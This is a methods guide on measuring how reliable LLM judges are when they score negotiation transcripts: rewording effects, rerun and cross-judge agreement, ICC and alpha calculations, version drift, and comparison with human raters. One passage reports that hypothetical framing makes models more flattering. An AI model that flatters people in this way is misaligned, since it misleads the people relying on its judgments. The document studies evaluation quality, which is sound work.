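Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges each item under two phrasings and ran each phrasing twice. They measured the effect of rewording as the agreement lost, in percentage points, beyond what a judge loses when the same phrasing is repeated. The reversal test uses the same kind of subtraction.

The average loss was 18.1 points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. It was much lower for yes/no questions about facts (5.7 points) and for choices between two passages or two responses (3.4 and 4.5). Much of the difference comes from having five scores to choose from. When the researchers counted 4 and 5 as "high" and lower scores as "low", the loss for coherence fell to 7.4 points. Most changes on the full scale were by one point.

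JudgeSense includes several recent models. These are some of the results for coherence:

| Judge | Agreement, same wording | Agreement, reworded | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.2% | 84.0% | 6.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 90.4% | 83.2% | 7.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.8% | 79.2% | 20.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 96.8% | 76.0% | 20.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67.0% | 61.6% | 5.4 |

Rewording the prompt reduces DeepSeek's agreement with itself the least, but DeepSeek is also the least consistent of the five judges. It gives the same score only two thirds of the time even when nothing has changed, so there is little agreement for rewording to reduce. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusion about wording from any result where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. Newer models are not reliably more consistent, and evidence on the newest ones is limited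 because JudgeSense includes no OpenAI models and Xu and colleagues tested only open-weight models.

Rewording can also change which agent scores higher. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) took judge prompts from earlier work, added four paraphrases of each, and ran them on five judge models and 12 datasets. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement was 0.89 across five runs of an identical prompt. Across the five phrasings, it averaged 0.40 in the paper's results by task, although the paper's text gives an overall figure of 0.24. Agreement among people given the same reworded instructions was 0.80.

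The researchers then used each phrasing to rank four models. On one set of chat dialogues, all five phrasings produced the same ranking. On factual questions with known answers, models changed places in 43% of the comparisons between phrasings, and the top model varied with the phrasing. This is surprising because judges' individual scores were steadier on factual questions than on open-ended ones. The four models may have been so close together on the factual questions that small shifts reordered them. Two similar negotiating agents could swap places for the same reason.

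The five phrasings' correlations with human scores differed by only about 0.02, and the best phrasing varied by dataset. Averaging the scores from all five helped more than picking the best one. On the three datasets with public human scores, the best single phrasings had correlations of 0.44 to 0.49, while the averages had correlations of 0.54 to 0.55. Subasic and colleagues note that some of this gain may come from judging each item five times, whatever the wording.

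They got even higher figures, 0.55 to 0.63, by keeping an item only if it got the same score under more than half of the phrasings. But this rule discards the hard cases. When they used the average score for those cases instead, the result beat plain averaging on only one of the three datasets. In a hiring study, the rule could remove the candidates whose flexibility was hard to judge.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) turns the rubric into a fixed specification before scoring and adjusts the distribution of the scores afterwards. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the method's agreement with human scores stayed fairly stable when the researchers reworded the rubric or reversed the order of its criteria. Agreement tended to shift more for methods that relied more directly on the raw rubric text.

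### What a negotiation judge reads and returns

Some choices arise only because a negotiation has two parties with secrets. PieArena makes these choices differently for its two judges, but the judges also have different tasks and prompts, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of any one choice. Researchers will have to test most of these choices on their own transcripts.

**Private instructions.** PieArena shows both sides' private instructions to its lie judge but not to its reputation judge. A judge needs the instructions to score honesty, but they may make courtesy scores less accurate, because a judge that knows how many points the candidate gave away could mark down its conduct for the poor deal. The start-date rubric already names June 1, so its judge doesn't need the instructions.

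**Model names.** PieArena hides the models' names and any earlier rankings from both judges. This is easy to do, but agents sometimes give their names during the negotiation, so the researcher should also search the transcripts for them. A judge might still recognise the style of its own model family, although PieArena found only small effects of this kind. Because PieArena hid the names throughout, it doesn't show how much hiding them helped.

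**One party or both.** The lie judge lists both sides' lies in a single call. This halves the number of calls, but a judge that has just read ten lies from the manager may be lenient about the candidate's two. No measurement of this effect in negotiations is available. A simple test is to swap the sides in the prompt, making the candidate side 2 instead of side 1, and check that the candidate's score stays the same. JudgeSense takes the same precaution when judges compare two answers, by presenting every pair in both orders.

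Bellibatlu and colleagues also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that sent items in batches of fifty. The model's agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. Batching may not be the only cause, because the program didn't let them set the temperature. Still, the drop is a good reason to send one transcript per call and to test the judge in the same software that will run the study.

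**Reasons before the score.** A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so an explanation that follows a score can't influence that score. In PieArena's lie prompt, the judge lists the lies first and counts them last. The start-date rubric lists its outputs as score, quote and explanation, but the prompt should have the judge give the quote first, then the explanation, then the score. The benefit may be small for models that reason privately before they answer. Giving reasons first also doesn't eliminate position bias, which Xu and colleagues found even with a standard prompt that required written feedback before the score.

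### Rewording the scenario

Every change described so far affects how a judge reads a finished transcript. Rewording the scenario instead changes what the agents read before they start talking. If their instructions say "keep your points confidential" instead of "never reveal your points", they may make different offers, and the researcher gets new negotiations rather than new scores for the old ones.

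Small changes in phrasing can alter how honest or flattering a model is, but the effects are noisy and tend to differ between models and tests. Hypothetical framing is one of the few changes with a consistent effect. It has made models more flattering, weaker models most of all. A scenario that begins "Imagine you are a hiring manager" might therefore produce more agreeable managers than one that begins "You are a hiring manager", though this is a guess that would be easy to test.

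A researcher testing the judge's wording should use the same transcripts for every version of the prompt. Testing the scenario's wording requires new episodes, with the judge's prompt kept fixed. The original scenario also needs plenty of repeats, because two episodes with identical instructions can end in different deals. If 20 runs of the original produce salaries from $105,000 to $120,000, the researcher can't learn much about the effect of rewording from four runs of the new version.

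When the judge sees the agents' private instructions, rewording the scenario also rewords part of the judge's prompt, so a change in the honesty scores could come from the new wording's effect on the agents or on the judge. Giving the judge the original instructions in both conditions avoids this, as long as the reworded instructions state the same facts.

### Testing several phrasings

Before the main run, a researcher can check the judge's prompt in five steps:

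1. Choose a fixed sample of pilot transcripts, perhaps 100, that includes both flexible and stubborn candidates and every agent in the study.
2. Write two to four new versions of the prompt that ask for the same judgment in different words. Give each version its own order of anchors and, if it covers several dimensions, its own order of dimensions.
3. Have two people check that the versions are equivalent.
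4. Score the whole sample once with each version and a second time with the original.
5. Compare the share of identical scores, each agent's mean score and the ranking of the agents.

The third step is easy to get wrong. A candidate who never hears another date satisfies "never proposes or accepts another date" but not "rejects every other date", even though the two look interchangeable. An early version of JudgeSense contained a factual question with its yes and no answers reversed, which made every judge seem more sensitive to wording than it was. Bellibatlu and colleagues now check that both versions allow the same answers, that each answer means the same thing in both, that both ask about the same quality, and that the wording really differs.

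Suppose the start-date rubric gives these mean scores for two agents:

| Version | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Original, second run | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Rewording 1 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Rewording 2 | 3.3 | 3.5 |

Rewording 1 lowers both agents' scores by 0.4 but does not change the gap between them, so it matters only for pass marks and comparisons with other studies. Rewording 2 reverses the ranking, and the second run of the original shows that ordinary noise is too small to easily explain the reversal. The average over the three versions is 3.4 for X and 3.2 for Y. The gap under the original wording alone is twice as large.

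If the ranking holds and the means barely move, the researcher can fix one version and publish it in full. If not, the researcher should average over three to five versions in the main run and report the results for each. The researcher shouldn't just choose the version that agrees best with human scores on the pilot sample. Subasic and colleagues resampled their data and found their five phrasings too close together to say which was best.

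Researchers disagree about which changes to the prompt a judge's scores should withstand. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) tests a single prompt only with typos, extra line breaks and synonyms, and treats a fully reworded or reordered prompt as a new instrument that needs a separate test. That is a sensible minimum for someone who always uses the same prompt and reports results as scores from that prompt. But a claim that one agent is more flexible than another is about the agents, so it should still hold when the prompt is reworded in a way that two careful readers consider equivalent.

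## Testing whether the scores repeat

A researcher can score the same hiring transcripts a second time in four ways, and each exposes a different kind of error:

| What changes | What the test can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same judge, same prompt) | Randomness in the judge's output | Every error that the judge repeats |
| The wording of the prompt | Dependence on one phrasing | Errors that occur under all the phrasings |
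| The judge model | Differences in how strict the judges are and what they reward | Errors that the models share |
| The version of the judge model | Shifts when an update replaces the old version | Errors that both versions make |

Rerunning the same prompt is the simplest of these tests, and a judge can pass it and fail the rest. For example, when Bellibatlu and colleagues reran a prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always repeated its scores, but it was less consistent when they reworded the prompt. Anyone who calls a judge "reliable" therefore needs to say what changed between scorings.

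### Calculating the ICC and Krippendorff's alpha

Suppose two judges, P and Q, apply the start-date rubric to five transcripts:

| Transcript | Judge P | Judge Q | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Average | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The ICC compares the variation between transcripts with the variation between judges and with whatever is left over. A leftover is a score minus its transcript's average, minus its judge's average, plus the overall average. With *n* transcripts and *k* judges, the three quantities are:

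- *T* = *k* × (sum of squared gaps between the transcript averages and the overall average) / (*n* − 1)
- *J* = *n* × (sum of squared gaps between the judge averages and the overall average) / (*k* − 1)
- *E* = (sum of squared leftovers) / ((*n* − 1)(*k* − 1))

In the table, the squared gaps for transcripts add up to 7.5, so *T* = 2 × 7.5 / 4 = 3.75. The squared gaps for judges add up to 0.5, so *J* = 5 × 0.5 / 1 = 2.5. Only transcripts 2 and 4 have leftovers other than zero. Their squares add up to 1, so *E* = 1 / 4 = 0.25. The two forms of the ICC are then:

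- Consistency: (*T* − *E*) / (*T* + (*k* − 1)*E*) = 3.5 / 4.0 = 0.88
- Absolute agreement: (*T* − *E*) / (*T* + (*k* − 1)*E* + *k*(*J* − *E*)/*n*) = 3.5 / 4.9 = 0.71

The second figure is lower because Q's scores average a point higher than P's. Both formulas measure the reliability of a single judge's score. Other versions measure the reliability of the average of several judges' scores and give higher values, so a report should name the version it used.

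Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between two scores of the same transcript, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between any two scores in the table. If we measure disagreement by squared differences, the values for the five transcripts are 1, 0, 1, 4 and 1, so *D*ₒ is 7/5, or 1.4. The ten scores form 45 possible pairs, whose squared differences add up to 185, so *D*ₑ is 185/45, or 4.11. Alpha is 1 − 1.4/4.11, or 0.66.

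Squared differences treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which the rubric's anchors don't guarantee. The ordinal form of alpha uses ranks instead and gives 0.68. The nominal form counts only whether two scores match and gives 0.05, because the judges agree exactly on just one transcript. A reported alpha is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher says which form it is.

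Both statistics also depend on how much the transcripts differ. In this example, the estimated variance is 1.75 for transcripts, 0.45 for judges and 0.25 for what remains, so the ICC is 1.75 out of 2.45, the same 0.71 as before. If the same judges made the same errors on five very similar transcripts, with a transcript variance of only 0.25, the ICC would be 0.25 out of 0.95, or 0.26. The low ICC for chat answers in the grading-scale study is another example.

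### Running the same prompt again

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight judges three times with identical prompts and settings. One task was to say whether a summary was consistent with its source. Another was to choose the better of two chat conversations or call a tie. Alpha across the three runs was:

| Judge | Consistency of a summary | Better of two conversations |
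|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the conversations. People who compared the same conversations agreed at an alpha of 0.48, so many pairs may have been too similar to judge reliably. Each verdict was also a choice between two options, which can flip more easily than a score tied to anchors.

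Turning off random sampling can make the runs match, but it doesn't correct any errors. On the summaries, Qwen3 was 79.4% accurate on an average run, 79.2% without sampling and 80.6% when the researchers took the majority verdict of three runs. The other two judges showed the same pattern. Some hosted models vary between runs even with random sampling turned off. For *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) set GPT-4o mini to a temperature of 0 with a fixed random seed and still got different scores from one run to the next.

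The evidence closest to negotiation transcripts comes from records of AI agents doing research tasks. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 scored 59 such records five times each. Alpha was 0.93 for whether the agent worked efficiently but only 0.63 for the quality of its plan. An automated search then rewrote the plan-quality prompt, tending to make the scoring criteria more detailed, and alpha rose to 0.81. But the search selected prompts for low variation between runs, and a prompt that gave every plan a 2 would have shown no variation, so a team that tunes a rubric for repeatability should also check its scores against people's.

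*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that two small language-model judges repeated their scores almost perfectly but matched human ratings poorly. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each graded 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average score of nine human raters were only 0.28 and 0.34, respectively, and Llama scored 23 points too high on average. The human raters agreed closely with one another, so disagreement among them can't explain the gap. Newer and larger judges would probably match human ratings better, but high repeat rates wouldn't show that they do.

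### Changing the judge

A judge that scores the same text consistently can still disagree with another judge. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how well aligned other models' sentence completions were, from 0 to 10. Across three runs on 100 completions, its ICC was 0.977 and 94% of its scores stayed the same. When GPT-4.1-mini scored the same completions, alpha between the two judges was 0.63, and their scores differed by 2.3 points on average. GPT-4.1-mini gave a 0 or a 10 to 81% of the completions, compared with 39% for Claude.

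Some of that disagreement comes from how the judges use the scale. But their rankings correlated at only 0.60, so they also disagreed about which completions were better. Dalerci and colleagues found the same with three judges from different companies. Alpha ranged from 0.42 to 0.68 depending on the metric, and the rank correlations were almost as low. Scores for the same text varied two to four times as much between judges as between runs of one judge.

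Reading the cases with the largest disagreements revealed a cause that a rubric could address. GPT-4o mini called an answer unfaithful unless the source stated the link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted reasonable inferences. Two judges could similarly disagree about a candidate who says "my dates depend on the salary". One might count this as willingness to consider another date and give it a 2, while the other might not and give it a 1. The team can settle this by adding a sentence to the rubric, whereas averaging the scores to 1.5 would leave the disagreement unresolved.

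Judges also differ in severity, the tendency to score everything higher or lower than other raters do. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, a gap of 219 points. That is equivalent to almost 0.9 points on the start-date scale. On four sets of English essays, the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of the score range, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

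Correlation with the human scores doesn't measure how lenient or strict a judge is. All 12 judges, including the most lenient and the strictest, had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, so a researcher who picks a judge by correlation alone could end up with either.

Severity does the most harm when scores decide who passes. With a pass mark of 600, essays that people passed but Amazon's Nova Lite failed made up 56% of the whole sample. Sunkavalli then used 100 essays with human scores to correct the judge's average offset. This cut the wrongly failed essays to 10% of the sample, but 16% now passed wrongly.

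The wording of the prompt can also change which judges are strict. The judges kept nearly the same order from lenient to strict after a paraphrase of the Portuguese rubric (Kendall's tau of 0.89), but the order changed more after a paraphrase of the English rubric (tau of 0.56). An offset measured with one version of the start-date prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

The audit also measured halo. When a judge scored all five writing skills in one call, its scores moved together more than differences in overall ratings across essays, skills and judges could explain. Scoring each skill in a separate call roughly halved this leftover correlation, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheaper judges. On the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters, although an initial comparison had suggested that judges might show more than trained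 people. Sunkavalli treats the comparison with people as unresolved. Separate calls are worth testing in a negotiation study if the researcher wants to say that an agent is honest but uncooperative, since halo hides that kind of contrast.

### When the judge changes version

A provider can replace a judge halfway through a study. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays:

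| Older and newer judge | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The changes follow no obvious pattern, even within one model family. All the models ran on Amazon's hosting service, so some of the difference could come from how the service ran them. Either way, a researcher using the scores faces the same problem.

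Suppose a researcher scores agent X's episodes in October with one version of the scoring model and agent Y's in November with the next. A drop like the one between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 would lower Y's scores by about half a point on the start-date scale, more than the 0.4-point gap between X and Y under the original wording in the earlier example. Y would look less flexible only because a later version scored its episodes.

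The simplest protection is to fix the exact version of the judge and score every agent's transcripts in one batch. If a study runs for months, the researcher can also keep a set of anchor transcripts and rescore them regularly. In the essay audit, comparing the two versions on 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the fifth, a 19-point change, took about 100 essays.

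Fixing the version doesn't guarantee that the model stays available. The provider cut off access to Sonnet 4 during the audit, between the Portuguese and the English essays. A researcher who has saved every transcript can at least score the whole study again with another judge.

### Splitting the variance by its source

Generalizability theory, a method from educational measurement, estimates several sources of error together. The researcher scores every transcript with every phrasing and every judge, preferably several times, and calculates how much variance comes from each source. Unlike testing one change at a time, this shows which source of error to spend money on reducing. The researcher can also use the results to predict how reliable an average over any number of phrasings, judges and runs would be.

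Here is an invented example with one judge. The variance between transcripts is 1.0, which is the real difference we want to measure. Phrasings raise some transcripts' scores and lower others', with a variance of 0.3, and reruns add a variance of 0.2. With *p* phrasings and *r* runs of each, the reliability of the average score is:

reliability = 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.3/*p* + 0.2/(*p* × *r*))

| Design | Calculation | Reliability |
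|---|---|---|
| One phrasing, one run | 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.2) | 0.67 |
| One phrasing, five runs | 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.04) | 0.75 |
| Five phrasings, one run each | 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.06 + 0.04) | 0.91 |

The last two designs both take five calls per transcript. Adding runs of one phrasing reduces only the 0.2, so it can't raise reliability above 1.0/1.3, or 0.77.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through a larger example with four phrasings, three models and five runs. The ratings are simulated, so they illustrate the method and don't show how real judges behave. Across reruns of one phrasing and one model, alpha is 0.91 to 0.94, which most researchers would happily report. Once phrasings and models count as sources of error, the reliability of a single rating is much lower:

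| Phrasings × models × runs | Calls per text | Reliability for ranking | Reliability for absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The two reliability columns correspond to the two forms of the ICC. Severity counts as error only in the last column, because a phrasing or model that lowers every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking.

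Real data show the same pattern. In the essay audit, differences among essays and topics accounted for 60% of the variance, the judges' severity for 17%, disagreement between judges about particular essays for 14%, and reruns for 8%. By these figures, an absolute score from one randomly chosen judge has a reliability of 0.60, and rerunning that judge any number of times would raise it to at most 0.65. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also reports that the choice of judge was most often the largest source of variance in its applications, and that extra runs mattered much less.

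*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) makes the sharpest argument against relying on reruns. Repeating a fixed prompt measures the noise in how the model generates its answer, but not the error from the prompt's phrasing, which is the same in every run. In a small pilot, Zhu's judge gave identical scores in both runs, so its repeat reliability was 1.000, and it would have been 1.000 however bad the scores were. In a simulation of a judge whose scores never vary under a fixed phrasing, changing the phrasing lowered the average reliability to 0.87.

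The number of phrasings matters for that test too. Zhu simulated studies with three phrasings, and 90% of the reliability estimates fell between 0.67 and 0.99, so a single study of that size gives only a rough estimate. Kishore recommends six to ten phrasings for estimating the variance. Adding judges is harder because the number of suitable models is limited. A researcher with two or three judges can limit the claim to "the scores this panel gives". In Kishore's example, this narrower claim raises the 4 × 3 × 1 design's reliability for ranking from 0.93 to 0.98.

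### More episodes or more scorings

Most negotiation studies compare agents' average scores, and the average varies mainly because episodes differ. The same agent can offer three dates in one negotiation and none in the next. If the variance is 1.0 between an agent's episodes and 0.2 between runs of the judge, the standard error of the agent's average is:

standard error = √((1.0 + 0.2/*r*) / *n*)

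Here *n* is the number of episodes and *r* is the number of times the judge scores each one.

| Design | Judge calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 episodes, scored once | 50 | 0.155 |
| 50 episodes, scored five times | 250 | 0.144 |
| 100 episodes, scored once | 100 | 0.110 |

Scoring each of the 50 episodes five times takes 200 extra judge calls and barely lowers the standard error. No amount of rescoring could bring it below 0.141, because the episodes themselves vary. Running 50 more episodes lowers it to 0.110.

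To compare two agents, we multiply the standard error by √2. With 50 episodes per agent, each scored once, the 95% margin on the gap between X and Y is about 0.43, so a gap of 0.4 could be due to chance. With 100 episodes per agent, the margin is about 0.30. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of half a point, we need about 76 episodes per agent if the judge scores each episode once. Scoring each episode five times reduces this to about 66 but raises the total number of judge calls from 152 to 660.

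That trade can still make sense when episodes are expensive, for example when people play the hiring manager. The formula also holds only if the episodes are independent. If the agents run at a temperature of 0 and produce nearly the same negotiation each time, 50 episodes may contain little more information than one.

### Errors that do not average out

Averaging over more episodes reduces only errors that vary from one episode to the next. If the phrasing favours agent X by 0.2 points in every episode, the measured gap between agents will still be off by 0.2 after 10,000 episodes, and the larger sample will only make the wrong gap look more certain. To reduce this error, the researcher has to average over several phrasings.

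Adding phrasings or judges won't remove a bias they all share. Kishore simulated ratings in which every model gave longer texts higher scores, adding 0.23 points more than the human raters did for each standard deviation of length. The combined scores still had high reliability and met every standard benchmark for agreement with people that the tutorial applied. The bias appeared only when Kishore checked whether the gap between model and human scores varied with text length. If agent X writes longer messages than agent Y, a judge with this bias would overrate X in every run and under every phrasing.

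A judge's severity usually, but not always, cancels out when two scores are compared. Sunkavalli found that judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones in two of the four sets of English essays, equally harsh on both in the third, and harsher on weak essays in the fourth. A judge that is harsher on flexible candidates would shrink the gap between X and Y, and subtracting a constant from its scores would not restore that gap.

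The scenario can also cause an error that more runs won't correct. If X offers other dates only when the candidate has a rival offer, 100 episodes of our hiring scenario, where the candidate has one, will make X look flexible in general. Testing X in other scenarios can correct this.

### How high is high enough

Dalerci and colleagues follow a common convention and treat an alpha above 0.67 as acceptable and one above 0.80 as good. The cut-offs come from content analysis, in which human coders sort texts into categories. Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha for that field, suggested relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.8. These are rules of thumb for coding texts, and no calculation shows that a negotiation study needs the same figures.

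A fixed alpha threshold can also accept a judge's scores on one metric and reject them on another when both repeat about equally well. On one set of coding tasks, Jia and colleagues report an alpha of 0.96 for the agent's logical consistency and 0.62 for its efficiency, so a threshold of 0.8 would accept only the first. Yet repeated scores of the same record varied by almost the same amount on both metrics, about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Alpha was probably lower for efficiency because those scores differed less from one record to the next.

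In Zhu's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked science answers against ten-item checklists. The internal consistency of its marks, meaning how similarly the items rank the answers, was 0.52, the same as for the correct marks. Requiring 0.8 would therefore have ruled out even a judge whose marks were all correct. In a simulation with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, Zhu raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers differ more.

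The required reliability should depend on how the researcher will use the score. Suppose a study needs only each agent's average. Even at a reliability of 0.5, where the error variance equals the variance between transcripts, the average over 200 episodes has a standard error of 0.10 if the errors are independent. That is precise enough to detect a half-point gap.

A reliability of 0.8 can be too low for a decision about one transcript. If the transcript variance is 1.0, the error variance is 0.25, so a typical error is half a point. The 95% range around a score of 3 runs from about 2 to 4. On the start-date rubric, that range covers candidates who only say they would consider another date as well as those who propose one. A company that wants to reject an agent over a single bad negotiation needs a more reliable score or a person to read the transcript.

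Researchers should use the absolute-agreement form of the ICC when they apply a pass mark or compare scores with an earlier study, because a judge's severity changes the result. They can use the consistency form to rank agents by one judge's scores. In either case, they should choose the statistic and its minimum acceptable value before seeing the results, and report the typical disagreement in points next to the coefficient. Readers can weigh a half-point gap between agents more easily against "the two judges were within one point on 90% of transcripts" than against an alpha of 0.74.

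## Comparing the judge with human raters

A judge that gives the same wrong score on every run will pass every test of repeatability. People have to score some of the same transcripts with the same rubric to find out whether the judge's scores are right. If three raters each spend ten minutes on each of 150 hiring negotiations, they need 75 hours in total, so it is worth planning the study before anyone starts reading.

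### Planning the study

1. Choose transcripts from every scenario and agent in the study, and from every score level. If the judge gives nine candidates in ten a 5 for start date flexibility, a random 100 transcripts will include only about ten lower scores. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, a benchmark of the values that AI agents act on, balanced their sample by model, difficulty and the judge's own score, among other things. A sample like this has to be weighted back to the real proportions before the researcher quotes an overall rate.
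2. Train the raters on practice transcripts that don't count. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tried out several professional teams on a pilot set, hired the most accurate one for each type of task, and went through its mistakes before the real labelling began.
3. Have the raters score alone and blind. They should get the same evidence and instructions as the judge, but no agent names, no judge scores and no scores from one another.
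4. Calculate how well the raters agree before looking at the judge. If careful people can't agree on which candidates were courteous, their average is a poor standard for any judge.
5. Compare the judge with the raters on each dimension separately, since a good average over seven dimensions can hide a useless score for honesty.
6. Set aside about a third of the transcripts until the rubric, prompt and judge are final, and report the results on those.

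### GPT-4 against online workers

The best-known comparison for social encounters is by Zhou and colleagues (2023). They took 200 random episodes from SOTOPIA and had pre-qualified workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, score each agent on the seven dimensions. The workers saw examples of good and bad annotations and wrote a reason for every score. The researchers then compared GPT-4's scores with the workers' average scores.

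The workers agreed moderately, with a Randolph's kappa of 0.503. This kappa assumes that raters who guess would do so evenly across the scale, so it stays high when nearly every score is the same, as on the secret dimension. The pooled figure therefore doesn't show how well the workers agreed about secrets or relationships.

GPT-4's correlation with the workers varied a lot by dimension:

| Dimension | A model played the part | A person played the part |
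|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Secret | 0.22 | not reported |

More than 74% of GPT-4's scores were within a standard deviation of the human average. When GPT-4 differed from the human raters, it more often scored too high than too low.

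When people played the parts, four of the six reported correlations fell. According to the paper's text, all but goal completion fell, but its table also shows a rise for social rules. That rise could easily be chance, since people played at most 80 parts. The financial-benefits correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.34, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.52 around the lower figure, so that fall is probably real. The figure for secrets is probably missing because GPT-4 gave every human player a 0, the top score, and a correlation can't be calculated when one set of scores doesn't vary.

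A researcher who plans to have people play the hiring manager should therefore validate the judge on transcripts that include people. The weak correlations that Cohen and colleagues found with human participants also support this. Because GPT-4 is long out of date, none of these figures can establish that a current judge is reliable.

### Eight judges and two annotators

*PieArena* has the most useful recent validation, because its transcripts are all negotiations. Eight models scored a large balanced set of them with the same two prompts, one for counting lies and one for rating reputation. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for reputation and 0.33 for lies. *PieArena* attributes the disagreement to the subjectivity of such judgments. That explanation is reasonable for reputation but weaker for lies, because the lie prompt defines what counts as a lie and includes both sides' private instructions.

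With the judges so far apart, *PieArena* used people to choose between them. Two annotators practised on the rubric and then independently scored 96 transcripts, 16 from each combination of three scenarios and two agent set-ups. They saw no model names and no judge's output. Their scores correlated at 0.76 for reputation and 0.64 for lie counts. Each judge's correlation with the annotators' average was:

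| Judge | Reputation | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.726 | 0.720 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.694 | 0.247 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.667 | 0.561 |
| GPT-5 | 0.663 | 0.755 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.611 | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.602 | 0.214 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.552 | 0.723 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.542 | 0.526 |

GPT-5 became the lie judge and GPT-5.2 the reputation judge. A judge that does well on one dimension may be a bad choice for another. Claude Opus 4.5 came second for reputation but sixth for lies, where its scores barely tracked the human ratings, and Grok came second for lies but seventh for reputation.

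The correlations reported for the chosen judges are probably a little too high. *PieArena* chose the judges by their correlations on the 96 transcripts, then reported the same correlations as evidence that they work. When several judges are about equally good, the one with the highest correlation owes its position partly to chance. If all eight had a true correlation of 0.65 with the annotators and made independent errors, the highest correlation on 96 transcripts would still average about 0.73, which is what GPT-5.2 got for reputation.

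That calculation overstates the problem. The judges read the same transcripts, so they share much of their chance error, and each transcript provides two reputation scores, one per side. For lies, only three judges had a realistic chance of being chosen, which limits the expected inflation to about 0.04. Sampling error matters more, because the 95% interval around GPT-5's 0.755 runs from about 0.65 to 0.83. Scoring a few dozen new transcripts with the chosen judges would remove the inflation, as does the held-out set in step 6.

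### How high a correlation can go

Human scores contain errors too, and even a perfect judge can't predict them. The limit depends on how well the annotators agree. If two annotators correlate at *r*, and they are equally accurate and make independent errors, then:

- reliability of their average = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)
- highest correlation a perfect judge could reach = the square root of that reliability

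For lies, *r* is 0.64, so the reliability is 1.28 / 1.64 = 0.78 and the limit is 0.88. The same calculation for reputation gives:

| | Lies | Reputation |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with the other | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Limit for a perfect judge | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Best judge with the annotators' average | 0.755 | 0.726 |
| Best judge with one annotator (estimated) | 0.68 | 0.68 |

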